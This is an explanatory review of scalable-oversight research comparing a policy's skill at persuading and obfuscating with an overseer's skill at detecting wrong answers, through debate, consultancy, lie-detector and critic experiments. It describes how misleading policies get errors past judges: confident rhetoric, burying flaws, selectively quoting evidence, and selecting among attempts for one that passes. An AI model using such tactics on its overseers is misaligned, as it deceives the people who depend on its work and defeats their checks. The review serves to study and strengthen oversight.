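# Persuasion Skill and Detection Skill in the Oversight of Policies Optimized to Mislead

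## Persuasion skill, detection skill and how each is measured

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how a weaker overseer, whether a person or a smaller model, can supervise a stronger AI system. The problem arises whenever developers train or deploy a system on work that nobody involved can fully check, such as long proofs or large changes to a codebase. Researchers usually start from the difference in general capability between the two sides. For instance, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) starts with a general rating for each model and uses the ratings to calculate how likely a weaker model is to catch a stronger one. But if training or instructions have pushed the stronger system towards misleading its overseer, the system's skill at getting wrong work accepted, relative to the overseer's skill at noticing it, may matter more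 than the difference in general capability.

Suppose a language model answers a competition mathematics problem with two pages of reasoning that end in the wrong number. Near the top, the solution splits the problem into cases and leaves one out. The rest reads well and follows correctly from that miscount. A smaller model, which could not have solved the problem, now has to accept or reject the solution, with help from a third model's short list of suspected flaws.

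The model that submitted the solution is the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever produces the outputs being evaluated. The smaller model is the judge, a role a person can also fill, and the model that reports flaws is the critic. The judge and critic together make up the overseer. The wrong solution can get past them in several ways. The critic may overlook the missing case, or find it but describe it so badly that the judge dismisses it. Even if the report is clear, the judge may still be persuaded by the policy's confident prose.

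### Four abilities

Solving is the ability to produce correct answers. The competence gap is the difference in solving ability between the policy and the overseer, and it is mostly what people mean when they call one system stronger than another.

Persuasion is the ability to make a judge accept a given claim. To measure it, an evaluator holds the answer fixed, changes what the policy writes around it, and counts how many more acceptances result. Obfuscation is the ability to make a flaw harder to find. In the example, the policy could persuade by adding a paragraph on how standard its method is. It could obfuscate by folding the case split into one dense line of algebra, which would make the flaw harder for the critic to find without making the answer more attractive. Detection is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, including wrong outputs designed to look right.

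The definition of persuasion is based on verdicts, not style, which matters because a text can sound pushy without persuading anyone. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used 41 persuasion techniques to write arguments for fixed answers to questions about images, and had three models rate how much rhetoric each argument contained. Across the techniques, these ratings did not correlate with how much the arguments reduced the rejection of wrong answers.

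Anyone who is good at one of these four things is often good at the others, but there are reasons to expect the abilities to diverge, so a single capability score may not capture them all. Rejecting a bad solution requires finding only one fault, which can be easier than searching for a correct answer. For example, multiplying two primes to check a factorization is far easier than finding them. Language models show the same asymmetry in *Hard2Verify* (2025) and similar work. *Hard2Verify* had three models check their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step, and the share of steps they judged accurately was almost always higher than the share they had got right. A model that accepted every step would score exactly its own solve rate, so any score above that rate reflects faults the model found. However, none of these models had any reason to hide a fault from itself.

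Judges may also accept wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly themselves. The judges that Cai and colleagues tested answered a set of easy questions correctly 93.2% of the time. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to the same questions, but only 77% when those answers came with persuasive arguments.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurements of how closely detection skill follows solving skill. It had 15 models write solutions and grade one another's on twelve benchmarks. Averaged over all problems, grading skill rises roughly linearly with solving skill, and on problems of medium difficulty the correlation exceeds 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the accept rate on right solutions and the reject rate on wrong ones) stays around 0.65 however good the grader is at solving, and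 on hard problems in the other subjects it barely changes. The competence gap is therefore a decent proxy for detection skill on problems of medium difficulty but a poor one on hard problems, where oversight is most needed.

Hidden-identity games measure the same thing more roughly. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) uses a simplified version of Mafia, a party game in which ordinary players try to work out who among them is secretly a killer, and scores models separately for lying and for spotting the liar. The best detector was Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model that clearly outperformed the much more advanced Claude Opus 4.1. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) let agents play a longer game of this type, in which they lie to win rather than because they are told to. In the post that introduced *Among Us*, they attribute frontier models' higher win rates to better deception,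 with no matching gain in detection.

A persuasion score depends on who is being persuaded. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and Vats (2026) had GPT-4o agents play 35 games of Mafia, gave the transcripts to GPT-4-Turbo, and used its failures to identify the mafia players as a measure of how well those players had lied. GPT-4-Turbo did worse on these transcripts than on transcripts of human games, and Kao and Vats conclude that language models deceive more effectively than humans do. They may be right, but GPT-4-Turbo may instead be better at spotting the way people lie, in which case another detector could reverse the ranking. A usable comparison needs several deceivers and several detectors. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark built on the related game Werewolf, criticizes earlier benchmarks for seldom eliciting sustained deception and measuring detection at the same time.

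### Three kinds of policy

The wrong solution in the opening example could have come from three quite different places.

The policy may simply have missed a case while trying to solve the problem, with nothing in its training or instructions favouring this mistake over one the judge would have caught.

Alternatively, the policy may have come from training that rewards approval, in which a judge scored its outputs and every wrong output the judge accepted earned the same reward as a right one. Features common to the accepted errors, such as a tidy layout or a flaw placed early where graders skim, therefore became more frequent. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

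Alternatively, researchers may make wrong output the goal by instructing the policy to deceive or rewarding it for doing so. They might ask it to hide a fault in a program, or reward it in training for each false claim that goes unnoticed.

Approval training and direct deception both produce what the later experiments treat as an adversarial policy, one whose training, selection or instructions favour wrong outputs that the overseer accepts. A policy that merely makes mistakes is not adversarial, however capable it is. Even without adversarial pressure, errors get harder to detect as policies get stronger. Zhou and colleagues found that the same grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared these rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so a different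 mix of problems does not explain the gap. They attribute it to weak models contradicting themselves visibly, while strong models carry an early mistake through a coherent argument, much as in the opening example. A judge's poor performance against a strong policy therefore does not by itself show that the policy is persuasive or dishonest.

Results on one kind of policy also transfer poorly to another. The evidence comes mainly from lie detectors, which test whether a model is asserting something it does not believe. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detection was nearly perfect when a prompt had asked the model to deceive, and at or near chance in all four settings when the deception was spontaneous. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares prompted lies with the behaviour of models trained to conceal something. On the trained models, every detector except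 a judge model lost much of its accuracy. Two of the detectors also did badly when a system prompt produced one of the same behaviours without any training, so training is not the whole cause, and some kinds of concealment seem hard for these tools to detect however they are produced.

In the same work, detectors did better on prompted lies when the lying model was more capable. Across 31 models, detector performance had rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 with a general capability index. This setting probably makes detection look better than it is, because nobody had told the models to keep clues for the judge model out of their written reasoning. Still, the result shows that detection depends heavily on which policy is lying, which complicates predicting oversight from capability alone.

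### What might decide the outcome

Four comparisons are candidates for predicting whether a wrong output gets through.

- The competence gap. Oversight fails as the policy's lead in solving grows, and it makes no difference what the policy's training favoured.
- Persuasion against detection. What counts is the policy's skill at making wrong outputs pass, by persuasion or by obfuscation, relative to the overseer's skill at catching them. Two policies that solve equally well can then fare very differently before the same judge.
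- Critic against judge. What counts is whether the critic detects flaws that the judge would have missed, and whether the judge can make use of the reports.
- The judge's detection skill alone. A good judge is good against everybody, and the policy's skill at passing errors adds little.

These explanations make different predictions, so experiments can distinguish them. If training a policy for approval leaves its solve rate unchanged but leads the judge to accept more of its wrong answers, the competence gap can't explain the change, and neither can the judge's skill if the judge stayed the same. If switching to a better critic helps while the policy and judge stay the same, that supports the third explanation. Few experiments vary only one of these factors, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence comes from experiments where using a stronger model improves solving, persuasion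 and detection at the same time.

### Separating a worse judge from a more lenient one

All of these tests need a measure of detection, and the obvious ones are misleading. A judge who rejects every solution catches every error, and accepting every solution gives high accuracy if most solutions are right.

The standard remedy is signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. The theory came from research on perception and is now also applied to lie detection, jury decisions and factory inspection. In this theory, each item produces an inner quantity in the judge, here how correct the solution looks, and the judge says yes when that quantity exceeds a threshold. Correct solutions look more correct on average than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between their means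 in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the distance from the judge's threshold to the neutral point midway between the means, where the two curves cross. A negative c means the judge leans towards yes.

Let H be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Cai and colleagues count rejections instead. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), the same two quantities become

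d′ = z(correct rejection rate) − z(incorrect rejection rate)

c = ½ [z(correct rejection rate) + z(incorrect rejection rate)]

The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. An overseer ultimately cares about the false acceptance rate, which is one minus the correct rejection rate.

A judge who rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones has z values of 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12 and c is about −0.22, which is slightly lenient. Suppose c falls by 0.45, the size of the average shift that Cai and colleagues measured when step-by-step rationales accompanied the answers, while d′ stays the same. The judge would still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well but would require less evidence to accept an answer, and the false acceptance rate would rise from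 20% to about 35%.

Better-hidden flaws could produce the same 35% if wrong answers came to look more like right ones while the judge's threshold and the appearance of right answers did not change.

| Situation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Judge more lenient | 35% | 4% | 2.12 | −0.67 |
| Flaws better hidden | 35% | 10% | 1.67 | −0.44 |

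In the last row c also changes, because the neutral point moves when one of the distributions does, but the fall in d′ is the sign that flaws are better hidden. The false acceptance rate alone doesn't distinguish the last two rows, which need different repairs. A stricter instruction can correct leniency. When flaws are better hidden, strictness reduces false acceptances only by rejecting more right answers, so the overseer needs a better critic or more time. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem in industry, where inspectors find fewer faulty items later in a work shift. This is usually because their criterion drifts, and the remedies for drift would fail if the inspectors had lost the ability to see the faults.

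A change in c reflects persuasion and a change in d′ reflects obfuscation only if the policy presents right and wrong answers in the same way. If it attaches a confident explanation to every answer, the distributions for right and wrong answers move up together and c falls. If it uses its most persuasive rhetoric only for wrong answers, only their distribution moves up, and d′ falls even though no flaw has become harder to find. Computing either measure requires testing both right and wrong answers.

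Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. When right and wrong answers are equally common, the more lenient judge in the table drops only from 85% to about 80% accuracy, although its false acceptance rate rises by 15 points. When nine answers in ten are right, its accuracy rises from 89% to about 93%.

The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Testing this assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal widths particularly doubtful. If the assumption fails, d′ varies with the judge's leniency. Another problem arises when a judge accepts every wrong answer, because the correct rejection rate is then zero and its z is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total before computing the rates.

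A judge who sees a right and a wrong answer side by side and has to pick one needs no threshold. If the judge has no preference for either position, the share of correct picks measures discriminability directly. Under the same assumptions, this share equals the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d′/√2, so the judge with a d′ of 2.12 would pick correctly about 93% of the time. Many debate experiments take this form, and their accuracy figures are comparable with accept-or-reject figures only after conversion.

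### Ratings from contests

Neither d′ nor c says anything about how skilled the policy is. For that, experimenters can borrow the Elo rating from chess, which turns a record of wins and losses into scores. Engels and colleagues play every deceiver against every detector, collect the win rates in a grid, and fit the ratings that best reproduce the grid under the rule

p(detector wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_deceiver − E_detector)/400))

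Each model receives one rating as a deceiver and another as a detector, both separate from any rating of its general ability. A detector wins half its games against a deceiver with an equal rating, about 24% when it is rated 200 points lower, and about 9% when it is rated 400 points lower. The rating formula's base of 10 and divisor of 400 are chess conventions. Only differences between ratings carry meaning, so a rating of 1,200 in one game cannot be compared with 1,200 in another. The ratings fitted to language models rise with general ability at different rates in different games.

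This is the most direct way to put persuasion and detection on one scale, but a rating reflects everything that helps a player win. If a game asks the deceiver to produce working code with a hidden fault, a better programmer gets a higher deceiver rating without being any better at hiding faults. The rule also gives each player a single number against all opponents, so it cannot represent a judge who sees through long arguments but falls for invented citations.

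### Selection for errors that pass

Suppose a laboratory estimates a judge's detection skill in the usual way, by showing the judge wrong answers from an ordinary policy. If the judge accepts 20% of them, the judge appears to catch four errors in five.

Now suppose the policy writes ten different wrong answers to the same problem and submits one that the judge would accept, if there is one. If each answer passes with probability 20%, independently of the others, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 89%. The judge's skill hasn't changed, and it would still catch 80% of a fresh random sample of the policy's errors. To keep the chance that at least one of the ten passes below 10%, the judge could accept only about 1% of individual wrong answers.

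The calculation assumes that the policy has ten wrong answers to choose from and can identify which will pass, either by trying them on the judge or by using a good model of the judge. It also assumes that the judge stays the same and learns nothing from the attempts. The weakest assumption is that each answer's chance of passing is independent of the others. If the judge accepts any answer on a fifth of the problems and catches every error on the rest, ten attempts are no better than one and the figure remains 20%. Real judges presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. However, the calculation also overrates the judge by holding the pass rate for a single wrong answer at 20%. Training can raise that rate by teaching the policy what passing errors look like, which it can then apply to new problems.

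This type of selection can occur without a dishonest policy. A common way to improve a model's results is to sample many answers and keep those that a grader accepts. Zhou and colleagues did this with 64 answers per mathematics problem. Accuracy for strong policies rose by at most about 10 percentage points, whether the grader was GPT-4o or the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither grader rejected enough of the strong policies' errors.

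The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends heavily on how often the policy is right. If the policy solves half of its problems, about 18% of the answers accepted by the judge who accepts 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones are wrong. If it solves one problem in twenty, the wrong share is about 81%, and training that rewards acceptance mostly rewards errors. With this judge, a policy that is weaker at the task gets a larger share of its reward from answers that merely look right. This effect works in the opposite direction from the competence gap.

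## Debaters selected for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected models' arguments purely for persuasiveness and found that judges became more accurate. The opposite would be expected, because a policy that submits whichever output a judge is most likely to accept should lead the judge to accept more errors. The claim that stronger debaters help judges comes largely from this experiment, and it holds only when an opponent challenges each argument.

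In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In a consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and the judge can question it but hears from nobody else.

### A story the judge cannot read

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and were about science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Khan and colleagues kept hard questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, and paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, so access to the text was the main source of the competence gap between them and the judge.

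Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen each other's earlier arguments. They could quote the story, and a tool marked the quotations that matched it word for word. The judge was told to trust only the marked quotations. A consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and could write 300 words per round, which kept the transcripts equally long.

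Any model arguing for the wrong answer was an adversarial policy, because it was instructed to get a false claim accepted, but it was not always an effective one. Khan and colleagues report that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and that the team changed the prompts to reduce this.

Twenty debaters built from four language models competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Two debaters argued over the same questions, then swapped sides and argued again. Each debater's win rate was the share of verdicts in its favour, so rating persuasiveness required no answer key. Elo ratings were calculated from the win rates using the same rule that Engels and colleagues later used for deceivers and detectors.

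The twenty debaters differed partly in how much selection their arguments had gone through. Under best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model, which has not read the story, picks the most persuasive. Under critique-and-refinement, another model writes N criticisms of a draft, the second model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. Both methods raised the debaters' ratings. Best-of-N raised them more, although its gains for GPT-4-Turbo levelled off after 16 versions.

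Best-of-N is useful here because it changes little besides persuasiveness. Picking the best of 16 arguments makes the output more convincing without improving the model's reading comprehension. But the choice of base model affected ratings even more than selection did, so comparisons between models still reflect general capability as well as persuasiveness.

With GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 arguments on every side, judges reached these accuracies:

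| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |

The figure for human accuracy with the full text comes from the dataset's annotators. Khan and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because they kept only the clearer questions. Human judges did equally well whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript.

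### The advantage of arguing for the truth

Selection makes the dishonest debater more persuasive too, so it is not obvious why judges should benefit. To find out, Khan and colleagues fitted two more ratings for each debater, one for the rounds in which it defended the right answer and one for the rounds in which it defended the wrong answer. When a debater meets a copy of itself, the Elo rule becomes

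p(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_wrong − E_right)/400))

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a rating difference of 200 points in favour of the honest debater. If selection adds 100 points to both ratings, both debaters become more persuasive, but the judge is still right 76% of the time. If it adds 150 points to the honest debater's rating and 100 to the dishonest debater's, accuracy rises to about 81%. If those gains are reversed, accuracy falls to about 70%.

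Here, selection for persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. Debaters had higher ratings when defending correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had copies of the same model debate a separate set of questions, and the judge's accuracy rose with the model's rating. The pattern also held for two other model judges, whose preferences had not been used in the selection.

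The likely reason is that the story supports the honest debater's answer. An honest debater that writes 16 drafts has 16 chances to find the passage that settles the question, while a dishonest debater will usually find only passages that look relevant, however long it searches. The honest debater can also quote the story against its opponent's claims. Within a model family, debaters with higher ratings did use more verified quotations. Honest debaters still had room to improve. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of them.

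The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was tested less thoroughly with people. Human accuracy was lower with two lower-rated debaters (79 and −60) than with the main debater (141), as the theory predicts. But the results for the two were very similar despite the 139-point gap between them. People and models seem to differ in what persuades them, so a debater's rating with model judges is an uncertain guide to its effect on people.

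### A consultant with nobody to answer it

In consultancy, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from best-of-N selection than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because models trained on human approval already argue well for correct answers, so selection has less room to improve those arguments.

Part of this fall follows from the design of the experiment. Let H and F again be the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. When consultants argue for each kind equally often,

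consultant's win rate = ½(H + F)

judge's accuracy = ½ + ½(H − F)

If a consultant argues for the right answer in half its cases and wins 80% of all its cases, the judge can be at most 70% accurate. Even if the judge accepts every right answer, those account for only 50 of the 80 percentage points, and the other 30 are wrong answers the judge accepted. If the consultant wins every case, the judge is 50% accurate regardless of skill. Debate doesn't limit accuracy in this way, because one side loses every round, so the average win rate is always 50%.

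This makes the downward trend in consultancy less surprising than it looks on a graph, but just as relevant. A policy that gets more of its answers accepted without getting more of them right will eventually show the same trend, because more of the accepted answers will be wrong.

Human judges in consultancies made mistakes mainly because they lacked evidence. In 74% of their mistakes, they had failed to draw out the quotation that would have exposed the consultant. The consultant had obfuscated by omission, quoting passages that seemed to support its answer and avoiding the others. A judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the contrary evidence if it exists.

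Repeating the verdict does not solve this problem. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo on the same transcript, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in debate but fell slightly in consultancy. Some of the model judge's errors in debate were apparently random, so voting averaged them out, whereas in consultancy the judge lacked the evidence for every verdict.

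### Skilled people and trained debaters

An earlier experiment used people to compare weak debaters with strong ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue over QuALITY stories before human judges who had not read them. They also ran the same protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

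| Who argued | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Skilled humans | 74% | 84% |

Judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy when skilled humans replaced GPT-4, as expected from the argument about truth's advantage. The difference between human debate and human consultancy was significant (p = 0.04), but neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human one. The four conditions also started at different times, and the group of debaters changed, so the results suggest but don't establish that skill has opposite effects in debate and consultancy.

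In consultancy, GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for a right one. Replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human consultants roughly tripled the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, from 13% to 40%. The judges had no access to the story in either case.

Signal detection theory helps separate the reasons. If consultants were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed about 88% of honest human consultants. On that assumption, d′ falls from about 1.77 with GPT-4 consultants to 1.43 with human consultants, which means judges were somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion c falls from about 0.24 to −0.46, which means they were also much more lenient. These estimates are rough because each condition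 had fewer than a hundred consultancies.

They also make it less certain how much of debate's lead comes from the debaters attacking each other. A debate judge compares a case for the right answer with a case for the wrong one, which is easier than deciding whether a single case is good enough. By the standard conversion, a judge with a d′ of 1.43 who saw both cases side by side would be right about 84% of the time, and judges in the human debates were right 84% of the time. The match is partly luck, and the same calculation for GPT-4 predicts 89%, while its debates reached only 78%. Still, simply hearing both sides might account for much of debate's lead.

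Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested this directly. In double consultancy, the judge reads arguments for both answers, but neither advocate sees the other's argument. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Refutation still improved accuracy, but by less than a comparison between debate and ordinary consultancy would suggest.

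In their main experiment, they trained the debaters instead of selecting among finished arguments. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained it to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. The model then debated copies of itself. It wrote pairs of speeches for each side of a question, and training moved it towards the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, and it never saw the story. The debate training never used the right answers as a reward.

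The debaters got better at winning, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained to persuade the same judge also became more successful, but without a matching improvement in accuracy. Accuracy did not rise with the model's skill in double consultancy either. The double consultancy result is weaker evidence, because Arnesen and colleagues trained all their consultants for single consultancy and used double consultancy only for evaluation. The experiment therefore doesn't show what effect training for double consultancy would have had.

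The choice of judge also mattered. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even when the consultant had not been trained to persuade. By the arithmetic above, such a judge can be at most 78% accurate on consultancies. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge partly to remove this bias, so consultancy's poor results do not come from a judge that was unusually likely to agree with the consultant.

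Arnesen and colleagues thus confirmed that pressure to persuade can improve verdicts in models whose weights had changed. The gain was a modest 4 points, however, and came from one small model and one dataset.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In all three experiments, the judge could not read the story, and the debaters' quotations from it were verified. This may explain much of debate's success. The judge had to rely on the debaters for information about the story, and the honest debater could support its case with verified quotations, which the dishonest debater could use only to mislead.

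To measure how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debaters argue without quoting, or quote without arguing. Judge accuracy fell when debaters could only argue and rose above the level of ordinary debate when they could only quote. The arguments were therefore helping the dishonest side, and the honest side's advantage came largely from the quotations. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct.

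*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate more broadly, on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage was being a less capable model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength judged.

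Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this is a weak test, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can easily make a judge less accurate. A stricter test compares judges who see a debate with judges who get no help. Debate did help judges when an article was hidden from them, though judges who could read the article did better still. On tasks with no hidden information, debate gave judges of moderate strength little or no advantage over answering the question alone.

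Stronger debaters still raised judge accuracy across a range of tasks, but by less than in earlier work. Best-of-N sampling had little effect. This is a problem for the original claim that more persuasive debaters help judges, because best-of-N came closest to raising only persuasiveness. Outside the hidden-story task, the evidence for that claim comes mostly from using more capable models.

One explanation, which favours debate's prospects, is that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for language models, because developers train and test them on answering questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training judges for the task could help. Another possibility is that truth gives a debater only a small advantage when the debater cannot point to something the judge can check. A judge can check a quotation against the story, but evaluating a disputed step in a logical argument requires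 some of the skill that the judge lacks.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a model than assigning it a side. Judges then believed the consultant equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so H equals F and d′ is zero. Such a judge adds nothing, because the accepted answers have the same error rate as the policy's answers overall. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges accepted the consultant's wrong choices much less often and its right choices slightly less often. The opponent had to object in every case, so this result does not cover a critic that can choose its own stance.

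### Current models and human judges

The models in these experiments are now old. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant, with no hidden document. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about technologies that most people know little about. One pair concerns whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and gave up. Judges chose a statement, read three rounds of argument and chose again. About half of the human judges in each experiment started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft exist.

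The human experiments, published in October 2026, cover 507 decisions. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it showed no real change, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate result comes from 92 people and the consultancy result from 80, because most of the other participants deliberated in groups or answered a different question after the debate.

The debate group started below chance, so even people who changed their answers at random would have improved on average. The direction of the changes is evidence against random switching. After debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched away from it. After consultancy, 16 of 39 wrong judges and 18 of 41 right judges switched, so the consultant moved people about equally in both directions. The consultancy judges' average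 confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is still unimpressive. If 92 people guessed at random, their accuracy would be at least that far from 50% roughly one time in six. Debate's final nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size. The evidence that debate corrected more beliefs than it damaged is stronger than the evidence that it made people reliable judges.

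Model judges produced mixed results. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
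| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 is not statistically significant. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = 0.041), so having an opponent in the debate did not clearly protect this judge from being misled. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from fairly good to about chance.

Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from debate and the dishonest debater had many chances to talk them out of a correct answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debater is moderate. On their account, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and the open models were too weak to follow the debater's arguments. They call this tentative because they did not vary the gap independently of other factors. The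 human results also don't fit it well, since people presumably had the largest gap and still benefited from debate.

Carro and colleagues did not vary the debaters' persuasiveness either, so their results bear on whether an opponent helps but not on whether more persuasive debaters would have helped more. The results also weaken the assumption that a model judge can stand in for a human one.

### A policy without an equal opponent

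Most policies in use do not debate an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) classes the ordinary case, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, as a form of consultancy. The findings on consultants therefore apply more directly to current practice than those on debaters, although an ordinary policy is seldom wrong half the time and usually is not instructed to mislead.

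For such a policy, the competence gap is a poor predictor of the judge's accuracy. When Khan and colleagues selected the best argument from larger and larger samples, accuracy fell even though the consultant knew the same story and the judge had the same skill. The consultant's growing skill at persuasion can account for that drop, but neither the competence gap nor the judge's skill alone can. Accuracy did not fall in every experiment. Arnesen and colleagues found only that it failed to improve, and best-of-N selection made little difference in the broader set of tasks. But a more persuasive lone advocate did not make the judge more accurate in any of these experiments.

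Adding an honest critic helps the judge only if the critic is persuasive enough. The equation for debates between copies of one model also covers unequal debaters, with E_right for the critic and E_wrong for the policy. Suppose that arguing for the truth gives a 200-point advantage between equally persuasive debaters, which corresponds to 76% accuracy. If the critic is 200 points less persuasive than the policy, that advantage is cancelled and the judge is right half the time. At 300 points, the judge is right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Gaps of this size are realistic, since the strongest debater that Khan and colleagues tested with human judges was rated 201 points above the weakest.

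An equally skilled opponent may not be enough either. Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have beaten the honest side, and that some false arguments may have flaws neither side can find. Khan and colleagues note that their models had been trained towards honesty, so the measured advantage of arguing for the truth could partly reflect the models' lack of skill at lying. A policy rewarded for deception would be better at lying, and a critic trained only against unskilled liars might not detect its lies.

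## Critics that judge answers better than the judge does

A debater assigned to attack an answer will attack it whether or not it is right. A critic that is free to agree gives the judge an opinion on whether the answer is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue that two conditions must hold for a critic to be useful: its opinion must be better than the one the judge would have formed alone, and the judge must check its claims instead of merely repeating them. Their experiments support the first condition better than the second, and neither was tested on an adversarial policy.

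### Critics as assistants to human graders

In an earlier study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people criticisms written by a language model to help them find flaws in answers. With this help, people found more flaws, including serious ones, and rated the answers lower. The lower ratings alone don't show better detection, because the criticisms may just have made people stricter.

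Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticize. If the critic and the policy both get larger, the critic won't necessarily find more flaws.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics, which OpenAI called CriticGPT, to review code. The training included programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs, so the trainers knew what a good critique should find. On bugs that models had made naturally, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

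The inserted bugs were deliberate, but people wrote them, so they can't show how a critic would perform against a model that had learned which bugs the critic misses.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a model called the proposer answers a task. The critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the answer and says whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions in two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. Unlike the judge in the hidden-story debates, this judge sees the whole task, so its disadvantage is in skill.

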